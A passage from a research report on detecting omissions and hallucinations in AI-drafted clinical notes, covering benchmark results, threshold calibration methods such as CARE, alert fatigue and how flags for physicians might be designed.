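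These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on one set of prompts or one model. They don't fully answer the objection, because the separate method also lists facts from the transcript, and the physician is a co-author. The benchmark also tests whether a fact from the transcript appears in the note, not quite whether a clinician would call the note deficient. The team acknowledges that no independent clinicians have labeled the benchmark's omissions, and that this is the main open question about its validity.

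### When the fact survives somewhere else

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its main location in the draft but still appears elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the five-step version flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate on intact notes.

Most of these notes are still missing something, because in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A checking model that accepts a mention anywhere in the note would pass the invented patient's draft if the nodule were missing only from the follow-up plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

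### Real notes need their own thresholds

The team also ran three of the checks on 261 census notes written by commercial scribes. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174. Each check kept its flagging rule from the benchmark.

| Check | Benchmark: detection / false alarms | Scribe notes: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary checking model | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
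| Five-step version | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

The false-alarm rates rose because real notes leave out more. Intact benchmark notes are nearly complete by design, while the five-step version found an average of two facts missing per scribe note. Some of the "false alarms" are probably real omissions, since the census used a strict standard and could have missed them.

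A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes. When the team lowered the single prompt's cutoff to flag only scores below 8, the prompt detected 32.2% of the scribe notes with an omission, with 5.2% false alarms. That was only slightly more than the ordinary checking model detected, but with about half the false alarms. The team chose this cutoff using the same notes, so it may do worse on new ones. No tested setting of the five-step version kept false alarms below 10% on real notes.

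When the system flags a note with an omission, it usually seems to identify the right one. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named what appeared to be the same missing fact as the census. The team matched the facts by shared words, without a clinician's review, so the count of 34 is approximate.

### Which facts belong in the note?

A good note leaves out most of what happened. If a system flagged every missing fact, physicians would have to dismiss most of the flags, and those who added the flagged facts instead would end up with long notes in which the important facts are hard to find. When Fox and colleagues extended the five-step rule to flag supporting facts as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but the system also flagged 35.7% of intact notes.

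A useful check depends on judging importance, and models don't do this consistently without guidance. Two models that graded the same details had a kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two other models reached 0.66. Under the rubric, a fact is critical if an error in it would plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different, or if the error removes a safety net, such as an allergy warning or a reason for follow-up.

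Even with the rubric, the models may grade too severely. Without seeing the model's grades, the physician author graded ten of the missing facts that had triggered flags and called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six of its grades. But the physician considered all ten facts important enough that a clinician would want them in the note.

OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, learns which information matters from physicians' past decisions. They used notes from 5,000 hospital stays, with about 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence by whether the physician's hospital course reflected it, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new stay, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences a physician would most likely have covered and asks a language model which of them are missing from the AI draft. This costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

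Two clinicians then reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten. When GPT-5-mini judged importance instead, the average was 3.3. These results are encouraging for discharge summaries and suggest that past practice is a better guide to importance than a model's general judgment. However, each item was a sentence, so two items could describe the same missing fact. Each item also came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have made it more persuasive.

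The UCSF comparison found that physicians' own summaries also have omissions. If physicians often forget findings unrelated to the reason for admission, a model trained on their summaries may learn to treat those findings as unimportant.

### The missing nodule

The invented patient's nodule is one of these incidental findings. *The FIND Program* explains that they get lost because the hospital physician who orders a scan usually isn't the one who looks after the patient later. In *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, many of the physicians interviewed were anxious about missing such findings, and lung nodules were among their examples.

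Most nodules are harmless, but *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, a nationwide study, found that 3.6% of patients had lung cancer within a year of a nodule diagnosis. More than 30% had no follow-up CT in that time. Patients who were alive and free of cancer after a year without a scan had a low risk afterward, so some of them probably didn't need one. But a physician can decide whether to order a scan only after learning about the nodule.

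The five-step method would handle her case as follows, provided that it worked on hospital records as it does on transcripts.

| Step | Result for the nodule |
|---|---|
| List the facts without seeing the draft | The CT showed a lung nodule, and the nodule needs follow-up |
| Grade their importance | Critical, because the next clinician would need to act on them |
| Look for each fact in the draft | Both absent |
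| Look again and require a quote | No quote found |
| Apply the rule | Flag the draft and name the nodule and its follow-up |

The system should list the nodule and its follow-up as separate facts, so that it can flag the missing follow-up even if the draft mentions the nodule. But a prompt limited to facts relevant to the reason for admission might exclude the nodule from the list, and no later step would bring it back. This risk is greater for a hospital stay than for a short consultation, because the list has to cover far more text. The stays in OmitEHR's data averaged roughly 580 sentences each.

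### A fixed checklist asks different questions

Another option is to check every summary against the same questions. *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) turned a guide on writing discharge summaries into 46 questions, such as whether the summary documents allergies, includes doses and explains each medication change. One clinician answered them for 50 summaries from a Boston hospital, and eleven models answered the same questions from the summaries alone.

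The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the clinician only moderately, with kappas of about 0.5. All eleven models rated the summaries less complete than the clinician did, so a hospital using them should expect unnecessary flags. The models also rarely recognized when the documentation was unclear. The clinician chose "unclear" for only 38 of 2,300 answers, and for those, Gemini 3 Flash answered yes 20 times and no 17 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered yes 15 times and no 20 times. Because there was only one clinician, we can't tell whether others would have chosen "unclear" in the same cases.

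A checklist like this would probably miss the nodule. None of the 46 questions covers incidental findings. One covers outstanding investigations and pending results, but the invented patient's CT is finished. The models are given only the summary, so they can't detect a CT finding that it omits. A summary with a list of tests and a follow-up appointment could pass every relevant question without mentioning the nodule.

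However, a checklist can reveal a gap in the source record itself. If the draft says the team reduced the apixaban to 2.5 mg but doesn't say why, the question about reasons for medication changes would expose the gap, even if nobody had written the reason down. The checklist covers plans to restart drugs the team stopped but not plans for drugs it reduced, so it would need another question to expose the missing decision about her discharge dose.

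A hospital could use both a short checklist for items every summary needs and a fact list for whatever is specific to the patient. It could also add a question about incidental findings to Dasula and colleagues' checklist, and have the model answer it from the imaging reports as well as the summary.

### Facts that never entered the record

Comparing the note with the source record can't recover a fact that the record doesn't contain, such as an examination finding that the clinician neither said aloud nor wrote down. A checklist could show that the note has no examination findings, but only the clinician could supply them.

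Sometimes the missing fact is in the hospital's record but not in the material the assistant received, as can happen with scan findings in the Epic tool tested in the Netherlands. A check that read only the same notes as that tool could miss the invented patient's nodule for the same reason the draft did. The check should therefore read the original CT report, even if the drafting assistant could not.

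## How many flags should a physician see?

No study has established the right number of flags. Every flag gives the physician a chance to catch an error, but it also takes attention, and physicians who see too many false alarms may stop reading the flags. The evidence favors a short list of items that could change the patient's care, with the thresholds for flagging set using the hospital's own notes.

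### What a check does to 1,000 notes

Suppose ambient scribes draft 1,000 notes and 154 have an omission, the rate Fox and colleagues found in their three-product census. The table applies detection and false-alarm rates from the omission benchmark to these notes, both for the five-step check that looks for each fact separately and for the single prompt that does everything at once.

| Check and setting | Detection / false alarms | Correct flags | False flags | Faulty notes missed |
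|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, stricter cutoff | 14.3% / 0.9% | 22 | 8 | 132 |
| Five-step check | 24.6% / 2.7% | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 57 | 52 | 97 |
| Five-step check, including less important facts | 59.0% / 35.7% | 91 | 302 | 63 |

With the five-step check, 38 of the 61 flags would be correct. A hospital that switched to the single prompt would catch 19 more faulty notes but get 29 more false flags. A physician who signs 20 notes a day would see from about one flag every two days to eight flags a day, depending on which of the four settings the hospital uses.

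A hospital can't freely choose a setting between these rows. Fox and colleagues report that most of the faulty notes the single prompt caught scored exactly 9 out of 10, so it would miss those notes if the cutoff were one point lower.

These rates are only illustrative, because both checks flagged far more often on real scribe notes at the same thresholds. At those higher rates, the five-step check would raise about 80 correct and 190 false flags per 1,000 notes, and the single prompt would raise about 131 correct and 374 false. Some of the flags counted as false would probably point to real omissions, but a physician using the single prompt would still see a flag on about half of notes.

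The share of correct flags also depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If a better drafting model left omissions in only 50 of the 1,000 notes, the same five-step check would raise 12 correct flags and 26 false ones. Physicians would see fewer flags, but about two-thirds would be wrong instead of just over a third. A hospital that upgrades its drafting model may therefore need a stricter check to keep physicians' trust in the flags.

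Flagging a whole note whenever any check finds a problem is close to useless, because it flags nearly every note. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), at least one checking model reported a hallucination in 86% of ambient scribe notes and an omission in 97%. Even notes that clinicians rated 5 out of 5 omitted about 21% of the facts in the case. Notes with more problems tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was weak (−0.15).

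### What overridden medication alerts suggest

Hospitals have long had a similar problem with electronic prescribing systems, which warn about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Physicians dismiss most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. People often blame alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after receiving too many, especially uninformative ones.

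But overriding an alert can be the right decision. In the studies that judged the overrides, reviewers considered 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. Physicians overrode 82% to 96.8% of dose alerts, and reviewers agreed with 43.9% to 88.8% of those decisions. The most common reasons physicians gave were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

Alerts about kidney function, the kind most relevant to the invented patient's apixaban, had a worse record. Physicians overrode 74.4% to 97.1% of them. The review's summary reports that 27% to 87.5% of these overrides were appropriate, although its table includes one study with only 12%. So physicians sometimes dismissed warnings they should have acted on.

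Clinicians were right to dismiss many alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's system classed as "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Almost half the alerts concerned a heparin injection prescribed alongside a newer oral anticoagulant, such as apixaban. The researchers attribute false alerts partly to a search window so wide that it could flag two drugs the patient never took together. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

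It is less clear that the number of alerts itself makes physicians dismiss them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care between 2010 and 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

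If extra reminders caused that 30% drop, clinicians would accept the most reminders in total when shown about three per visit. A fourth would lower the total, because the loss of attention would outweigh the added reminder. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have had sicker patients and less time for each reminder. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

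Clinicians in the study didn't become less responsive to new reminders in the months after they were introduced. Repeated reminders for the same patient seem to have mattered more than familiarity with the reminder. Stanford's MedAgentBrief wrote a new draft every morning. If a tool like that repeated a flag the physician had already answered, the physician would see it every day until discharge. It should probably repeat an answered flag only if something relevant has changed, such as the patient's creatinine.

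Override rates for medication alerts don't predict how physicians will treat flags in drafted notes. A prescribing alert usually interrupts someone doing something else, and it often applies a general rule that ignores the patient's circumstances. A flag in a draft reaches a physician who is already supposed to be checking it, and can point to a specific conflict in that patient's record that the physician may be able to resolve in seconds.

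But false flags could cause the same harm in both settings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing false alerts and so overlook real ones. Hospitals may be able to prevent much of this by removing a few bad flags. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, eleven of one institution's 1,500 types of interruptive alert accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

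### CARE: choosing a threshold from local examples

A hospital can decide how many errors it will tolerate, then use the method that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *CARE* to find the flagging threshold that meets this target. Otherwise, it could guess a threshold and see whether physicians complain.

The hospital starts with a set of its own source records and AI-drafted summaries. Someone labels each summary sentence as supported or unsupported, and labels each source sentence by whether it is important and whether the summary covers it. In the study, GPT-5 did this labeling, using a human-written summary to judge importance, but a hospital could have clinicians do it instead. A cheaper checking model, GPT-5-mini in the study, then scores every sentence, and the method sets thresholds on those scores to control two risks.

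- **Hallucination risk** is the probability that a summary contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag.
- **Omission risk** is the average share of a document's omissions that the system leaves unflagged. Here an omission is an important source sentence whose content the summary lacks.

To find hallucinations, the checking model grades each summary sentence five times. "Supported" counts as 1, "partial" as 0.5 and "unsupported" as 0, and the sentence's score is the average. Suppose the draft for the invented patient includes "apixaban 5 mg twice daily, resumed after kidney function recovered". If the model grades it "supported" twice, "partial" twice and "unsupported" once, the score is 0.6. The system flags every sentence with a score at or below a threshold λ, so a higher λ means more flags.

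Let n be the number of labeled documents and k the number that contain an unflagged hallucination at a given λ. For a target risk α, the method chooses the lowest λ that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 350 documents and a target of 15%, k can be at most 51, because 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. The method chooses the λ that produces the fewest flags while leaving at most 51 documents with an unflagged hallucination. Adding 1 to k treats the next, unseen document as a failure, which makes the rule slightly cautious. One such calibration, on hospital courses from a public dataset, gave a λ of 0.60, which would just catch the invented apixaban line.

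The rule controls the risk on average if new documents resemble the labeled ones. It controls only the errors that the labels capture, so a hospital could meet its 15% target and still never flag that the decision about the hypothetical patient's dose is missing from the note.

### Why the two omission thresholds belong together

For omissions, the checking model scores each source sentence on its importance and on how likely the summary is to omit it. CARE flags the sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds.

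Setting the two thresholds one at a time can make the system miss more omissions than the hospital intended. Suppose a hospital sets the importance threshold first and misses 15 of every 100 true omissions, which is its target. It then adds the other threshold so that physicians don't have to read facts already in the summary. If this also removes 17 of the remaining 85 omissions, the system misses 32 of 100. When Bedi and colleagues tried this approach on five datasets, the average share missed ranged from 18.8% to 49.8%, against a target of 15%.

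CARE tests the thresholds in pairs. Each threshold has 21 possible values, so there are 441 pairs. The method starts with the most permissive pair, which flags the entire source record, and moves to stricter ones in a fixed order. At each pair, a statistical test checks whether the labeled documents give enough evidence that the omission risk is within the target. The method stops at the first pair that fails and uses whichever earlier pair flags the fewest sentences. This calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a pair that meets the target.

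With a 15% target, calibration takes at least 19 labeled documents. With only 18, even if the system missed nothing, the test's result would be at least 0.85¹⁸, or about 0.054, which is above the 0.05 limit. More documents allow stricter thresholds. On the study's private discharge summaries, CARE flagged about 330 source sentences per document after calibration on 25 documents, and about 249 after calibration on 100.

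### The price of meeting the target

Both average risks stayed below 15% on all five datasets, but the amount of text physicians would have to review varied widely. The table shows results for the three datasets most similar to the notes discussed here, using drafts by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of the draft | Summary sentences flagged | Hallucinations flagged | Source sentences flagged | Omissions flagged |
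|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded consultations | 3.7 (13.7%) | 87.5% | 15.2 (29.3%) | 88.7% |
| Hospital course, public data | 2.3 (13.5%) | 85.7% | 71.4 (62.0%) | 89.5% |
| Discharge summary, private data | 8.1 (22.6%) | 94.9% | 235.8 (65.7%) | 90.9% |

The number of hallucination flags looks manageable, since a physician would check about eight sentences per discharge summary. CARE also tested rejecting any summary with too much doubtful content, which met the same risk target but discarded 28% to 84% of summaries.

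The private discharge summaries drew on an average of 24.5 notes per stay, from which CARE flagged about 236 sentences (66%) as possible omissions. In the team's study with clinicians, reviewers spent about eight seconds per source sentence on the whole task, including editing. At that pace, 236 sentences would take roughly half an hour, Liang's upper estimate for writing a discharge summary from scratch. Flagged sentences might go faster. Combining duplicates would also help, since about 19% of flagged sentences repeat text flagged earlier in the same stay, but about 190 would remain.

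The study defined omissions broadly, which is part of the problem. In a sample of 16 hospital courses, GPT-5 labeled 279 source sentences as omissions, about 17 per document, and two clinicians labeled nearly as many. The AI summaries in that dataset also averaged about 17 sentences, so a physician who added every missing sentence would double the length of the summary.

The number of flags also depends on the drafting model. To meet the same hallucination target, CARE had to flag 36.8% of the summary sentences when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hospital courses instead of Llama, and 44.8% when GPT-5 wrote them. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more sentences that the checking model rated as only partly supported. A hospital should recalibrate whenever its vendor changes the drafting model, and shouldn't assume that a newer model will need fewer flags.

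Whether a system meets its target also depends on who labels the errors. Bedi and colleagues applied the thresholds to 46 documents that two clinicians had labeled. CARE flagged 88% of the sentences the clinicians considered hallucinated. On the consultation notes, it missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other. It therefore met the 15% target by only one clinician's standard, though the sample was small, with 15 consultations.

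### What happened in 75 reviews

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether the flags help clinicians. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents from the public datasets. They highlighted important information missing from the summary and then edited the summary. Flags appeared in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

| Average per review | Without flags | With flags |
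|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Time | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The rise to 79.0% is large, but an omission counts as covered if the system flagged it, whether or not the clinician noticed it. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by only about ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They highlighted about half of the sentences the system flagged.

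The study provides no clear evidence that the flags improved the final summaries. When GPT-5 relabeled the edited versions, omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. With flags on screen, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences, compared with 47% without them. But they corrected flagged hallucinations no more often than unflagged ones (51% versus 58%), so the flags don't explain the difference.

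The clinicians saw an average of 25 omission flags per review, of which only four or five (17.7%) matched an omission that GPT-5 had labeled. The clinicians' own highlights matched even less often, at 15.2%. The study used an earlier version of CARE, so the current thresholds might produce different results. It also took place outside normal work, and a physician with a patient waiting to go home might not spend 11 minutes on a summary.

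### A guarantee about averages

A 15% omission risk target means that an average of at most 15% of omissions go unflagged across documents. Good results for some patients can offset bad ones for others, so more than 15% may go unflagged in an individual patient's summary. Among the recorded consultations, CARE missed an average of 5.7% of omissions. It missed none in most documents, but missed every omission in about one document in a hundred.

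In the private discharge summaries, which are long records, CARE missed 9.1% of omissions on average, but it left at least one unflagged in 93.6% of documents. If the invented patient's summary had 20 omissions and the system flagged 19, the summary would count as a success when measured by the share missed, which is only 5%, even if the unflagged omission was the lung nodule.

The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for each type of patient. A hospital could meet its target overall while missing far more errors in long stays or on one ward. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the hallucination threshold on shorter private discharge records and tested it on longer ones, the risk rose to 17.5%, above the target. A hospital should therefore check the results for long and complicated stays separately.

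A lower target would reduce the misses but add flags. Bedi and colleagues suggest a lower target where missed content would be especially harmful, such as in discharge medication plans. This seems more practical than one low target for the whole record, because a medication list is short and few physicians would object to extra flags on anticoagulants.

### Ranking flags by possible harm

CARE counts a missing diet preference and a missing cancer follow-up equally if the labeler considered both important. A physician with two minutes would want to see the cancer follow-up first. One way to order flags is to multiply the chance that a flag is right by the harm of not acting on it. In an invented example using the UCSF study's 0-to-7 harm scale, a missing follow-up plan has a harm of 5 and another missing detail has a harm of 1. A 30% chance that the plan is missing gives 1.5, while a 90% chance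 that the detail is missing gives 0.9. Harm scores are imprecise, but the example shows why a doubtful flag can deserve a higher place than a nearly certain one.

Ranking also lets the hospital limit the number of flags directly. OmitEHR can show the physician the ten most likely omissions, however long the record is. This keeps the workload predictable but doesn't control how many omissions are missed because they rank below tenth. CARE controls the share of omissions that are missed but lets the workload grow. A hospital could combine the two approaches by setting a strict target for missed omissions in a few dangerous categories, such as doses, allergies and unfinished follow-up, and capping the number of flags for everything else.

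Research on medication alerts offers some evidence for separating severe warnings from the rest. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug interaction warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, but only 34% at the one that didn't. The first hospital may have blocked those orders outright, which would explain the 100% acceptance, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the gap is poor evidence of how much sorting alone helps.

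A severity label works only if severe flags are usually right. Prescribers at the teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of the "very severe" interaction alerts, so the label alone was usually not enough to change their decisions. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, critical alerts were relevant more often than alerts overall (44.8% versus 28.6%), but more than half of them were still irrelevant.

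Someone also has to decide what counts as severe. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* recommends sorting alerts this way but found no consensus on how many levels to use or what to call them. The danger also depends on the patient, which a general drug database can't account for. Grades for omissions may be easier to agree on. An independent clinician used the written rubric from Fox and colleagues to grade 12 errors in the census. Nine grades matched the originals, and the other three were one step away.

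Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI system that sorts its feedback on clinicians' decisions by severity. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), green needs no action, yellow is advice, and red requires the clinician to review the problem before continuing. The invented patient's apixaban dose would be a good candidate for mandatory review at discharge, since the physician has to choose a dose anyway. The nodule would be another if nobody has recorded a follow-up plan. A missing detail about her diet could wait in a list that the physician opens only if there is time.

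Once the flags are in use, a hospital needs more than the override rate to revise the ranking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends also tracking why clinicians override alerts, how long they take to respond and what happens to patients afterwards. If physicians dismiss most apixaban flags because they have already settled the dose with the pharmacist, the system may need access to the pharmacist's notes. If they dismiss the flags without opening them, the hospital is probably showing too many.

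## What should a flag say, and where should it appear?

A flag should identify one item, show the sources that make it doubtful and include a question the physician can answer in seconds. It should appear beside the line it concerns but outside the note itself, so that the signed version contains the physician's answer without the flag. No study seems to have compared different forms of flag on clinical notes, so support for this design comes from a few small experiments, older documentation practice and what we know about how the errors arise.

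The table shows six forms of flag for the invented patient's apixaban. The last hospital order was for 2.5 mg twice daily, but nobody decided on a discharge dose.

| Form | Applied to the apixaban | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "Apixaban, likely 2.5 mg twice daily" | A clinician's own doubt about a diagnosis | Readers can't tell a system's guess from a physician's judgment |
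| Blank | "Apixaban ____ twice daily" | A word or number the system doesn't have | Gives no reason, and can survive into the signed note |
| Color | The line appears in yellow | Drawing the eye in a long draft | Doesn't show what is wrong, and unmarked text may look safe |
| Source link | The dose links to the last order | Checking one statement quickly | The source may be outdated, and an omission has no text to link from |
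| Question | "Which dose should she take at home?" | A decision only the physician can make | Takes time, and the wording can steer the answer |
| List of open items | "Apixaban: discharge dose undecided" | Missing content | Easy to leave unopened |

### Which doubts belong in the signed note?

Clinicians often hedge, and they adjust the hedging in AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* compared drafts and final versions of 62,811 note sections from outpatient visits at the University of California, where clinicians used two commercial scribes. The researchers searched the passages that clinicians had reworded for 536 terms, most of them expressions of doubt such as "likely" and "maybe". Clinicians added hedging to a passage that had none in 4,803 sections and removed all the hedging from a passage in 3,135.

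Part of that difference comes from length. The clinicians' versions of these passages were about 43% longer than the drafts and contained about 49% more of the listed terms, so the rate hardly changed, at roughly three per 100 words in both. The list also includes everyday words such as "or" and "if".

The individual swaps are better evidence that clinicians wanted less certainty. They most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and the reverse isn't among the ten most common swaps. But although clinicians made 3,440 sections less certain, they also made 2,516 more certain, and endocrinologists on average made their drafts more certain. An assistant that hedged everything by default would therefore need correcting too. Some of the added hedging may also have little to do with the clinical evidence, since clinicians in an earlier interview study described phrases such as "low suspicion"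 as legal protection.

These edits mostly concern clinical uncertainty, which we can distinguish from the system's doubt by asking what would settle the matter. If the answer is a biopsy, a culture result or more time, the uncertainty belongs in the signed note. If the signing physician could settle it by opening the chart or making a decision, the system should raise a flag instead.

Hedging is a poor substitute for such a flag because a hedged guess can stay in the record for a long time. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* planted possible diagnoses in old hospital records. Google's Gemma 4 26B, a 2026 model, repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do. At most 0.6% of the planted diagnoses turned into confirmed ones.

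Keeping the hedge did not stop the guess from being repeated. In the sample a clinician checked, seven of the repeated diagnoses had no support in the record, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard summary-quality scores did not detect the problem.

### How a tentative remark becomes a diagnosis

Drafts can also lose doubt that the clinician expressed, which Fox and colleagues call "hardened uncertainty". In one consultation, the clinician told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note, written by a clinician rather than an AI model, recorded a definite diagnosis. In the team's audit of such notes, hardened uncertainty was the third most common kind of discrepancy, after missing facts and outright errors.

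Spoken doubt probably gets lost from the note because people hedge differently in speech and in writing. A clinician who would write "probable contusion" may say "I think it's a contusion" to the patient, and "I think" is easy to mistake for filler. The assessment section also calls for a list of diagnoses, where "contusion" fits better than the full remark. After sign-off, the next clinician cannot tell that the first one was unsure.

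The test on 1,200 clinical documents found that language models, too, often make tentative statements sound more certain. This happened far less often with the planted diagnoses, perhaps because the researchers had worded each one as an explicit open question. A clinician who wants the note to keep a doubt would do well to state it plainly, for example "this could be a contusion, but I haven't ruled out a fracture".

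A draft note that misstates the clinician's level of certainty rarely needs a flag. If the transcript is clear, the assistant can correct the note without prompting the clinician. It should prompt the clinician only if they sounded sure at one point and doubtful at another, and the prompt should quote both remarks.

### The transcriptionist's blank

Before language models wrote notes, medical transcriptionists typed them from physicians' dictation. In *Verbatim Transcription* (2006), the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), a US professional body, told transcriptionists who couldn't make out a word to leave a blank and flag it if a correction might change the medical meaning. It told them never to close up the gap, because the report would then look complete.

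AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025) still forbids guessing and states that "an accurate report is more important than a complete report". Before leaving a gap for the physician, a transcriptionist should try to fill it by replaying the audio at different speeds, looking for the same information elsewhere in the document, checking the patient's chart and asking a more senior colleague. The physician resolves any remaining gaps before signing, and some record software can require this.

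AHDI also knew that transcriptionists could send too much back to the physician. The 2006 statement opposed hospital policies that made them type every error as dictated and flag it, because they could have corrected many of the errors themselves and each flag delayed the record. The 2025 guideline warns that frequent blanks may mean a transcriptionist is avoiding research or trying to work faster. It also says outsourced transcriptionists tend to leave more blanks because they often can't see the patient's record. An ambient scribe without access to the chart has the same problem.

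A transcriptionist usually notices when they can't make out a drug name, but a language model may fill in a plausible one. Leaving a blank therefore helps only if the system first detects that something is missing.

Models sometimes mark a gap themselves. One AI-written summary that Bedi and colleagues reproduce has the line "Current medications for heart failure (not specified)". This is much better than an invented list, but it is ordinary text, so a physician could sign the note without noticing it, and the next clinician would still not know what the patient takes. An empty field would be safer, because the software could recognize it and ask the physician to fill it.

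If the system left the apixaban dose blank with no explanation, the physician would also have to look up the two candidate doses and the reason for the change, which the system already has.

### Does unmarked text get less scrutiny?

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has suggested a color signal on the note, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Green would indicate certainty, and yellow would prompt the physician to read the draft more closely because the system couldn't recognize a word or had detected a conflict.

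Yellow seems reasonable, but green would suggest that a note is more reliable than current checks can establish. Suppose a hospital gave a green mark to every note that passed the five-step omission check. At the rates used for the 1,000 notes in the previous section, 939 notes would be green, and 116 of those, or about one in eight, would have an omission. A physician who skimmed notes because they were green would miss most of these omissions. A system that uses color should therefore use it only to mark doubt.

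Color also leaves the physician to work out what the problem is. Bedi and colleagues' system puts red marks on draft sentences that may lack support and blue marks on source text that the draft may omit. In one example, it marked 6 of 33 summary sentences red, and 2 of those 6 were unsupported. One false alarm was a line about adding carvedilol 25 mg twice daily "to help with blood pressure control". The doctor had prescribed that dose, and it appeared unmarked on two other lines. The system probably marked the line because of the stated purpose, which the doctor hadn't mentioned when prescribing the drug. A physician who saw only a red line would naturally check the dose instead.

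Bedi and colleagues' study with clinicians shows little sign that physicians read unmarked text less carefully once some lines are marked, though such an effect is plausible. The system marked 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3%. They therefore found about half of the omissions it missed (22.3 of 43.3), the same share as clinicians who worked without it. Clinicians using the system also corrected unflagged hallucinations at least as often as flagged ones.

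This is weak reassurance, though, because the clinicians were co-authors who knew that the system could miss errors. A physician who has used reliable marks for six months may behave differently. The clinicians also found the marks only moderately helpful, rating the red ones 3.7 out of 5 on average and the blue ones 3.5. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so relied less on the marks.

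The reliability ratings in the diagnosis trial had a clearer benefit, but those physicians were judging a few suggestions about a case, not reviewing the dozens of lines in a discharge summary.

### Links to the source

A link to the source lets the physician check a statement without searching the record. Some tools link a whole sentence or paragraph to a document, while *Traceable Text* (2024) describes links from individual phrases in a summary to the matching source text. Phrase-level links suit medication lines, since the drug, the dose and the reason for a change may each come from a different note.

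Short, specific passages seem to be more useful than long ones. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked AI answers about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents. With each answer, they saw either passages that the researchers' tool had identified as the basis for the answer, the results of an ordinary text search, or no source. They said the tool's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. One participant complained that the text search output "looks more like a search result than provenance". When participants had no source or an inadequate one, they often resorted to keyword searches.

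Participants found long passages hard to interpret, even when the tool included only what the answer needed. A link to a four-page progress note would probably not help a busy physician much. The flag should show the relevant words and their date, with the full note one click away. However, participants rated only usefulness, which doesn't establish that they caught more errors.

A link can also make a wrong line look verified. If the draft lists apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily and links it to the last order, the physician who follows the link will find that dose, but not the home dose or the recovered creatinine. When sources conflict, the system needs to show all of them.

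Researchers could test whether links help in medicine by adapting the design of *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). Participants judged AI answers about science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Each participant had either the full article, three retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. A clinical version could plant wrong doses in discharge summaries and measure how often physicians accept them with each kind of support. The explanation would need particular attention because a fluent argument for a wrong dose might persuade physicians to leave it in.

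### Turning gaps into questions

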